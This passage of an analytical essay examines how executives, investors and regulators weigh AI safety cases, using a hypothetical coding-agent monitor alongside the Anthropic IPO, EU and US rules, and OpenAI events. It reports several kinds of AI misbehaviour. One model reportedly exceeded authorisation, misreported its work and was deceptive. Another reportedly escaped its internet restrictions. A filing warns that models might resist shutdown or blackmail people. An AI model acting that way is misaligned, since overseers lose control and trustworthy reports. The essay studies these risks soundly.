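| Explain | Describe the system and its risks to a colleague without notes, then answer questions | The colleague can restate the dangers and safeguards correctly |
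| Predict | Say what would happen after changes that an expert has kept secret, such as half as many human overseers | At least five of six predictions are right or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Spend 90 minutes looking for objections that nobody has recorded | An expert judges at least two to be new and credible |
| Revise | Suppose the measurements of the code checks prove unreliable, and find the smallest repair to the argument | The repair follows the method's rules about confidence |

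These tests are much harder to pass than a question like "Are you comfortable with the risk?" A director who hasn't understood a good briefing can still repeat it, but would struggle to predict the effect of a change it didn't mention.

No executive could pass every test on every technical detail, so the method also allows what Barrett and colleagues call "warranted deference". A decision-maker may rely on an expert for part of the argument if they understand what that part does and can give good reasons for trusting the people who produced it. A Larch director who couldn't check the statistics on the monitor's catch rate could still defer to the analyst if she knew that a second team had repeated the calculation, and could herself explain what would follow if the true rate were only 80%. Her good opinion of the head of safety would not be enough, because her reasons must come from the analysis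 and evidence behind the safety case.

The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. One member of Barrett's team, playing RobotCorp's decision-maker, understood the role of the AI model's internal architecture but nothing more about it. This didn't matter because the decision depended on how the whole system performed. Another didn't understand where the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000 came from, which the team had never derived, or what a delay would cost. The decision depended on both. Under the method, a decision-maker who doesn't understand something the decision depends on must learn more, justify relying on someone else, or not decide.

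### How RobotCorp's decision changed

RobotCorp's chief executive began by asking whether the company could use an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The safety team first hoped to rely on DeepMind's safety case about scheming. But that case covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which did not come with the model RobotCorp was buying. Its reviewers had also assumed that severe harm began at $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

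The team narrowed the proposal to product developers and added safeguards. RobotCorp would check every change before it entered the product code, using tools that the agent could not access and whose weaknesses did not overlap. The tools would also examine the agent's full history of changes, much as Larch's engineer wants his monitor to do. Physical controls on the robots would limit the damage from any bad code that got through.

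Nobody had yet built these safeguards or gathered evidence that they worked, so the team changed the decision. RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to keep paying for the safeguards and the evidence, and the decision about deployment would come later. This seems sensible, because RobotCorp can stop spending money more easily than it can recall faulty robots. But the team did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity, which is probably the first thing a real executive would ask for.

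The project shows that the method can improve a proposal, but not that it improves executives' decisions. Four people played the roles over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Barrett and colleagues did not try the tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests would work or whether a busy board would agree to take them. Test-takers would also mark some of their own answers. The researchers leave open what happens in a long chain, where a chief executive trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers.

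Understanding the risk doesn't guarantee a good decision either. An executive could pass all five kinds of test and still approve a dangerous release to earn a bonus or keep up with a competitor. The tests would at least make it harder for that executive to claim later that nobody had explained the danger.

### What OpenAI's board was told before November 2023

Deference also depends on honest reporting, and people close to OpenAI disagree about whether its board received it. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

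Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working. Altman said soon afterwards that he strongly disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, pointed to a law firm's review that had concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the removal. Toner's account and the review's conclusion could both be partly right, since the directors may have received inaccurate information about safety but removed Altman because they had lost trust in him more generally.

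None of these statements was made under oath. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted for the removal, testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said much of his material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and acknowledged relying on second-hand knowledge. His testimony is strong evidence of what he told the directors, but weak evidence of what Altman had told them about safety reviews.

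Larch's directors could avoid much of this uncertainty with little effort, because checking whether a safety review took place is far easier than checking whether a model is safe. The advisory group could send the board a signed list of the required reviews, with dates and results, and directors could question the head of safety without the chief executive in the room.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

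On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company had intended to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI gave no new release date (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*).

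The main public explanation came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. Jain also said that the new model was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

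According to the newspaper's report, the model sometimes carried on with a project during tests without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that Jain described the model as having done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. None of these company statements and press accounts was made under oath.

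This decision was separate from an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

An executive can follow OpenAI's reasons without knowing how to read a test transcript. Customers would give the model more freedom than they gave its predecessor, but would have less reason to trust its reports of what it had done. The company also had an older version on sale, so it would still have a product to sell if it didn't release the new one. Larch's head of safety could present her doubts to the board the same way, by stating what the customer would rely on, how the agent fell short, and what the company could sell in the meantime.

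Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was, because they don't know the scores or what result would have been good enough. They also can't tell how much other pressures mattered. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over models that had broken into outside systems, and its chief executive had just backed calls for slower development. In November OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A later release is therefore still possible, and OpenAI's board would then need to know whether the model had improved or the standard had changed.

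## What convinces investors

A fund manager considering buying shares in Larch next year will probably never see a test transcript. She invests other people's savings and has to decide whether the shares are worth their price, so she will treat the monitor's twelve misses as a possible cost. She will ask how large that cost is, how likely it is, and what Larch would have to spend to avoid it.

### How a safety failure costs a company money

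An AI model's failure can hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or lost trust among business customers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. If Larch's agent damaged a bank's payment software, for example, the bank could sue and other banks could cancel their subscriptions. A regulator might then require a person to approve every change, which would remove much of the reason to buy the agent.

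Larch can estimate the lost subscriptions fairly well but can only guess at the liability, because courts have had little chance to decide who pays for damage by AI agents. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a pending lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company would have to bear the uninsured losses itself until it went bankrupt.

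Safety can also bring in money. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the company's commercial success therefore follows from its safety work (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). The fund manager could check this for Larch by asking its customers whether they chose the agent because of the monitor, and how much extra they would pay for a better monitor.

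An investor also has to consider what safety costs. Delays are especially expensive for AI developers because their products become outdated quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A delay also saves little, since a developer must keep paying for computers it has already reserved. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*).

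### When a two-month delay pays for itself

Suppose the fund manager compares releasing Larch's agent to everyone now with releasing it in two months, after Larch has repaired the monitor. The figures in this example are invented.

| Cost to Larch | Amount |
|---|---|
| **If it waits two months** | |
| Lost profit on sales | $8 million |
| Customers who sign with the competitor | $3 million |
| Work on the repair | $1 million |
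| Total | $12 million |
| **If a serious incident happens** | |
| Compensation and legal fees | $60 million |
| Customers who leave | $100 million |
| New security and compliance work | $25 million |
| Lost sales while the agent is off the market | $15 million |
| Total | $200 million |

She thinks the repair would prevent three-quarters of serious incidents. If *p* is the probability of a serious incident without the repair, then waiting saves Larch an average of 0.75 × *p* × $200 million, or $150 million × *p*. This is more than the $12 million cost of waiting when:

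*p* > 12/150, or 8%

If the probability is 10%, waiting saves $15 million on average and is worth the cost. If it is 5%, waiting saves only $7.5 million, so Larch's shareholders would do better with an immediate release.

The delay's 8% break-even point depends heavily on the other estimates. If the repair prevented only a quarter of serious incidents, the break-even point would rise to 24%. If the competitor were also running late and Larch lost no customers to it, the break-even point would drop to 6%. If an insurer paid the $60 million in compensation, it would rise to about 11%, unless the insurer lowered Larch's premium because the monitor had been repaired.

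A convincing safety case can weaken the financial argument for more safety work. Larch claims that its trial with 100 customers has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. If the fund manager believed that the same figure applied to a full release, she would value the repair at no more than $15,000. To persuade investors to welcome a $12 million delay, the head of safety would have to explain that the low figure covers only the trial.

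The calculation also leaves out harm that Larch would never have to pay for, and it fails entirely for the worst outcomes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The same is true of every other investment, so the risk of extinction gives the fund manager no financial reason to buy a different company's shares, even if she is as afraid of it as anyone else. She has more reason to worry about a smaller disaster that ruins Larch but not its competitors, or about voters frightened enough to demand strict laws.

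### What the law makes a company disclose

A company that sells shares has to attract buyers and warn them about what they might lose. Executives and bankers promote the shares mainly in a roadshow, a series of meetings with large investors shortly before the sale. The prospectus also describes the business favourably, but lawyers write its risk section mainly to protect the company from later claims that buyers were not warned.

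Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue the company if its registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Larch's directors will therefore have a personal reason to ask about the twelve misses before the sale.

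A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. An unlikely disaster may therefore be material if it could destroy the company.

If Larch warned buyers that its monitor misses harm spread over several changes, they would struggle to claim later that Larch had misled them about this. A vague warning that "our safeguards may not be effective" would protect it less. Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had discovered a privacy flaw in one of its products but told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit over this proceed,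 and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Larch should therefore say that the monitor has missed harmful changes in tests, rather than that it might. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's prospectus described at least one event that had already happened, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the company's coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets in 2025 and succeeded against a few.

Opinions can mislead investors too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable for an opinion if it leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. If Larch wrote "we believe our agent is safe" without having run any relevant tests, it could be liable even if its executives sincerely believed the statement. But the court said that investors should not expect every known fact to support a company's opinion. Larch would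 not have to report every engineer's objection, though it would be unwise to leave out a written warning from its head of safety.

The law also restricts what a company may say outside the prospectus. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, it gave no price or number of shares and said the announcement was not an offer to sell any. It later declined to answer a columnist's questions, citing these restrictions (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026)). The SEC checks whether the disclosures follow its rules but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment or the company's models are safe.

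After the sale, the main federal rule against securities fraud requires proof that a company misled investors deliberately or recklessly. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, but that half-truths can. Larch could therefore leave the monitor out of an ordinary product announcement. If it advertised the 94% catch rate, it might also have to explain what the monitor missed.

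### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers were doing it by hand.

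These cases concerned what a product did, which investigators could check against the company's records. A claim that a model is safe is harder to disprove. Courts also often dismiss vague boasts like "we take safety seriously" because no reasonable investor would rely on them, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace precise safety claims with vague ones. The fund manager should want precise claims. If Larch told her that the monitor caught 188 of 200 ordered changes, she could hold the company to that figure.

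### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. SEC rules require a short summary when the risk section is longer than 15 pages.

Anthropic gave the unusual warning that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and that models might resist shutdown or try to blackmail people to stay in operation. It also warned that if its models help build their successors, they could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate properly.

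Anthropic also told investors that safety might not be profitable. According to Yeni Şafak, it acknowledged that safety measures could slow it down relative to less cautious competitors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, to serve its public purpose, the company might delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. The Los Angeles Times quotes Anthropic's warning that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

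A draft of the same filing described one of the company's main advantages as a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). This resembles what Amodei had told *Fortune*. Both this claim and the warnings can be true, because safety work could help sales in most years and still delay a particular model. But an investor needs to know which effect is larger, and she can't learn that from such general statements.

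Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Thezvi argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety. The State of AI, a website, argues that public warnings about extinction used to have few downsides for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a risk factor in a prospectus is a statement to investors for which the company can be held legally liable.

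That argument is weaker than it seems, because a company can be sued for leaving out an important risk but rarely suffers for including one that never materialises. The warning about existential risk therefore suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought omitting it would be unwise, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely the company's leaders think a catastrophe is. The admission that safety measures could slow the company's progress is more informative, because it might discourage buyers.

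### Who can stop a release

Suppose that Larch, an AI company, promises investors it will delay any model that fails a safety test. A fund manager should ask who could make Larch keep that promise at the end of a bad quarter. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks the same about Anthropic, which divides control among several groups.

| Group | What it can do | Limits on its power |
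|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead | The board and the Trust must approve if the argument relies heavily on other companies' AI posing similar risks |
| Board of directors | Oversee the company, with help from a safety and risk committee | The Trust can replace a majority of its members |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors | It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly |
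| The seven founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters | They do not elect the Trust's directors |
| Other shareholders | Vote on general matters, if their shares carry votes | The founders can outvote all of them together |

The founders hold their majority through a single special share that carries no right to profits. The Trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

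These arrangements make it hard for outside shareholders to force Anthropic to release a model early. They offer less protection if the founders want to release it. The Trust could replace directors who agreed with the founders, but this would probably take longer than releasing a model. According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

Shareholders can do little if the Trust neglects its duties. Sharma explains that an investor or group can enforce the Trust's terms in court only if it has held at least 10% of certain voting shares continuously for a year and keeps holding them throughout the lawsuit. For comparison, all the shares in the public offering made up only about 5% of the company by value.

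In a note written before the filing became public, the research company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but said the filing could lower it to as little as 5.5 or raise it to as much as 8.5. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

Sharma proposes that boards decide in advance who can pause a release, set aside enough money to survive the pause, and agree on what happens to managers who ignore it. He wants the finance chief to work out the effects of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. This is a useful test for Larch, because its promise to wait isn't very credible if it has only $10 million in the bank and a two-month delay would cost $12 million.

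Anthropic could easily afford one such delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to filing figures quoted by thezvi, and received roughly $79 billion more from the share sale. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so it could lose a full quarter's revenue and still have most of its money. On the first day of trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic has enough money to keep this promise for a while, but whether it does will depend mainly on the founders and the directors.

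SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that went public in June 2026, concentrated control in its chief executive, Elon Musk. Investors worried about a dangerous release would have to trust him alone, rather than seven founders and a trust, as at Anthropic. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, according to Yeni Şafak, so investors could not compare its prospectus with Anthropic's.

### Shareholder votes on AI

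Shareholders in American companies can also propose a resolution and put it to a vote at the annual meeting, though most such resolutions are only advice to the board. Several have concerned the risks of AI:

- At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a request for a report on the risks of false information produced by AI.
- At Apple in February 2024, 37.5% supported a request from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines.
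- At Netflix in June 2024, about 43% supported a similar proposal.

All three proposals failed, but a vote of 43% against the board's advice is unusually high. It shows that many investors wanted more information about AI, although none of the proposals was about catastrophic risk. Shareholders who voted against them may have thought that the company already disclosed enough, or that a report would waste money.

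A similar proposal at Anthropic could not pass without the founders' support, because it would get only 49.9% even if every other shareholder voted for it. The results therefore show other shareholders' support more clearly when the founders' votes are excluded. If a proposal that the founders opposed got 20% of all votes, it would have won about 40% of the other shareholders' votes.

Ignoring shareholder proposals about safety may be a financial risk for a company, because safety complaints can lead to very large settlements. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised policy issues at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The settlement doesn't prove that the shareholders' proposals would have prevented the harm.

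### What the share sale shows

By 16 November, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace*). Anthropic had expected a price of $70 to $78 but set it at $83, and the offering raised $81.3 billion. On the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% above the offer price even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

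Investors could have ordered Anthropic's shares for very different reasons, so their orders don't show that they had read the warnings and found its safety argument convincing. One fund manager might believe that safe models attract business customers. Another might think that safety work slows Anthropic down but that its revenue will grow quickly anyway. A third might have no opinion about safety and plan to sell the shares the next morning.

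Investors who spoke to reporters during Anthropic's IPO roadshow talked mostly about competition and growth. *Investors flock to Anthropic IPO but question durability of AI lead* (Vinn, Wang and Hu) reports that they were asking whether the company could stay ahead of rivals such as Google, and whether Claude could succeed in office work beyond coding. One investor complained that Anthropic had not answered some questions in detail, and another said the bankers at one meeting mostly read out prepared remarks.

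The banks estimated that Anthropic's 2028 revenue would be $270 billion to $280 billion. One investor's forecast was about 30% lower, a difference of roughly $80 billion. When revenue forecasts differ by that much, spending a few billion dollars on safeguards would hardly change anyone's valuation.

The comparison with SpaceX doesn't settle the question either. SpaceX eventually raised $85.7 billion, according to Moran, with a very different system of control. Investors were willing to spend enormous sums on both companies, but the companies also differed in their products, prices and prospects. Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without the Trust, so the sale cannot show whether Axios was right to expect a discount.

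If Anthropic's shares fall the next time it delays a model for safety reasons, while its rivals' shares hold steady, that would suggest investors expect the delay to cost more than it saves. But they might instead be reacting to the news that the model was dangerous.

Interviews with people who chose not to buy would also help. Vinn and colleagues describe one, the investor with the low revenue forecast, who studied the offering and decided against it. The article doesn't mention safety as a reason.

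## What convinces regulators

An official who examines Larch's release acts under a law that gives her certain powers over certain companies, and she may have to defend her use of them in court. She owns no shares in Larch and has no launch to protect, so the monitor's 188 catches in 200 trials matter to her only if they bear on a legal duty Larch had.

### How an official reads a justification

She starts by working out which duties apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. California's law on frontier developers has a threshold of 10²⁶. If Larch used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model inside its agent, it would have to give European officials a full justification but would have no duties under the Californian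 law. If Larch had built the agent on another company's model, most of these duties would fall on that company.

She then compares the evidence with the duty. If Larch had to test its monitor before release, it met that duty by running the 200 trials, and would have met it even if the monitor had caught only 100 changes. If Larch has to keep the risk acceptable, the twelve misses count against it until it explains them.

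A regulator needs to check the result without relying on the people who want her to accept it. The scoring rules, the complete results and some transcripts that she picks herself would help her much more than a summary of the trials, which gives her little to check.

Someone at Larch must also answer for the decision. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, covers machines such as driverless cars and not frontier models, but two of the problems it describes would arise at Larch. One is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a complex system that nobody can tell who was responsible for the result. The other is the "liability sink", an operator who takes the blame for an AI's output without having created it or being able to correct it. Larch's safety case relies on customers' reviewers to catch half of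 the harmful changes that the monitor misses, so an official could fairly ask what Larch has done to help them.

The regulator also has to be able to defend her own decision. Larch might appeal against an order to stop, and after an accident a parliament might ask why she never gave one. Ryan and colleagues point out that lawyers will then use the safety case to work out how and where the risk arose. If liability depends on fault, a company that assessed the risks diligently and followed good practice has a defence. But engineers have not agreed on what good practice is for machine learning, so Larch can't just cite a standard. Minutes showing that the board discussed the twelve misses before it voted would help its defence more than even an excellent memo written after the accident.

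### Steps or goals

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do, while a goal-setting rule specifies what it must achieve and leaves the company to argue that it has done so.

A prescriptive rule for Larch might require every coding agent to have a monitor that catches at least 95% of the harmful changes in a government test set. If the monitor catches 94%, Larch fails, whatever its head of safety argues. An official with little technical training could enforce this rule. But if nobody thought to include harm split across several changes in the test set, a monitor could score 100% and still miss all such harm in real use.

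A goal-setting rule might require Larch to keep the risk of serious harm acceptably low. Such a rule covers split changes even if nobody in government has heard of them. But the official then has to judge an argument by people who know the system much better than she does, and two officials may judge it differently. Even so, Buhl and colleagues report that after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics complained that prescriptive rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

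Goals can be specific. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a test British courts have used since 1949, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Larch's $200,000 repair to the monitor had no business case because most of the $1 million of damage it would prevent fell on other people. If that damage were injuries, which the British law covers, Larch would have to make the repair whoever bore the harm, because the repair costs a fifth of the harm it prevents.

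Most regulatory systems mix the two kinds of rule. The European system sets a goal for the risk and prescribes much of the paperwork.

### The European model report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The European Commission lets developers of models with systemic risk rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to comply with the Act. Developers who do not adhere to the Code must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means" and report their measures, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties took effect in August 2025, but officials could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

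The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, commits a company to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or someone gets around the safeguards.

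Suppose one of Larch's criteria is that the monitor must miss no more than 10% of harmful changes. It missed 12 in 200, or 6%, but with only 200 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 9.6%. Allowing for this statistical uncertainty leaves only 0.4 percentage points to cover the possibility that the agent recognises tests, that customers' code is harder to monitor, or that attackers study the monitor. An official could reasonably reply that Larch meets its criterion but has no safety margin.

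Before release, the company explains its reasoning in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The table lists some of what the report must contain, with examples of what Larch might write.

| Required content | What Larch might write |
|---|---|
| A detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, with safety margins | The monitor, the customer's reviewer and the cap of 100 customers together keep the risk within our criteria |
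| Foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold | We give the agent access to customers' live systems, or it learns to hide changes in a new way |
| How the company made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it | The head of safety recommended a limited release, and the board approved it after reading an outside tester's report |
| All relevant test results, with the methods and scoring | 188 catches in 200 trials, in which testers ordered every harmful change |
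| The safeguards and their limitations | The monitor reads each change separately and misses harm spread across several |
| Plans for the next six months | We will replace the monitor with one that reads a series of changes |

The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If Larch sent only five of its 200 trials, the chance of including any of the twelve misses would be about 27%. With 50 samples, it would be 97%. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so Larch should send the misses even if they aren't in the random sample.

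The company must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately supply an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Larch would therefore need its argument ready at launch, but could finish writing up its tests afterwards. A company must update the report if something seriously undermines its argument, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

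The Code also deals with responsibility. A company can satisfy that part if a board committee oversees the risk and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or products. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice president may not fit this structure, though the company could give the monitoring to someone else or show that another arrangement works.

The model report's effect will depend on its readers. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to hire as aggressively as Britain's AI Security Institute. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. If the AI Office has too few people who can question companies' justifications, companies will learn that they only need to write long ones.

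### State laws in America

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require less argument than the European Code does.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as in California |
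| What they must produce | A safety framework and a detailed model report for the AI Office | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Must they argue that the risk is acceptable? | Yes | No, but they must follow their own framework | No, but they must follow their own framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
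| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 turns a company's published promises into legal duties. If Larch were large enough for the law to apply and its framework promised to test the monitor before every release, skipping the test could cost it $1 million. The official would not have to decide whether the agent was dangerous, which makes the law easy to enforce. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a framework that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" is hard to violate.

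The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Larch's own safety case sets the threshold for a disaster at one death or $10 million of damage, so an incident could meet Larch's definition and still fall far below California's threshold.

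New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and copied much of California's approach. A lawyer working from the original bill would therefore prepare Larch to make an argument about reasonable risk that no official in New York will ask for. Larch's lawyers should also read the latest official text of Illinois's SB 315 and confirm that it has become law before they tell the board that it adds a duty.

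A company can use one framework across jurisdictions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that draws mainly on the European Code and also on SB 53. Larch could publish a framework like this and add the European justification for each model.

### How documents look from outside

Officials and campaigners often have to work from documents that companies designed for their own engineers. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked 19 outsiders what they thought of such documents. Thirteen worked for civil society organisations and six were legal experts with experience of AI regulation. All but three were in the United States.

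In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, each participant described an ideal document, thought aloud while reading a real one from Google, Microsoft or Meta, and then discussed hypothetical scenarios. The documents covered responsible AI topics, such as face detection and the choice of posts on Instagram, rather than catastrophic risk. Participants thought documentation was worth having but described four barriers to using it to protect people.

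One criticism was that the documents put the company's needs ahead of those of the people affected. They reported a model's accuracy, for instance, but a researcher remarked that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Developers can use accuracy to judge whether a model works, but lawyers can learn little from it about what someone might do with the model.

Participants also suspected companies of choosing which models to document. A company could publish a good account of a mature, harmless model and nothing about the one that most needed scrutiny. Some saw a legal reason for this, since a company that writes down a possible harm may find it harder to deny later that it knew about it.

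Others objected to treating disclosure as a remedy. An attorney who read Microsoft's note on software for detecting emotion in text found the listed limitations so serious that disclosing them did not seem enough to justify selling the product. Some thought the documents shifted responsibility to users by telling them to make good choices instead of explaining the company's own choices.

These complaints explain why a document can be useful to a developer but of little help in holding anyone to account. An engineer who wants to use a model needs to know how it performs, while an official needs to know who decided that the performance was good enough, what they knew at the time and what rule they had to follow. Participants similarly wanted documents to record who had framed the problem and which policy choices lay behind decisions that seemed technical.

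Six legal experts cannot represent regulators in general. Many of the other participants criticise technology companies as part of their work, but the study took place at Microsoft, and some people refused to join because they objected to research funded by a technology company. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that their sample was, if anything, too friendly to the industry.

The European model report addresses several of the complaints. Its random samples and complete results make it harder for a company to show only the flattering parts, and the company must explain how it reached its decision. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and outsiders, including most of the study's participants, may get only a summary.

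### Compliance on paper

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case should have caught the danger. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly reading the reports. The review traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, and people who assumed this treated the safety case as paperwork.

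Every part an official might look for was there, including a list of hazards, a contractor's analysis and an independent adviser. Someone who checked only that each part existed would have approved the aircraft.

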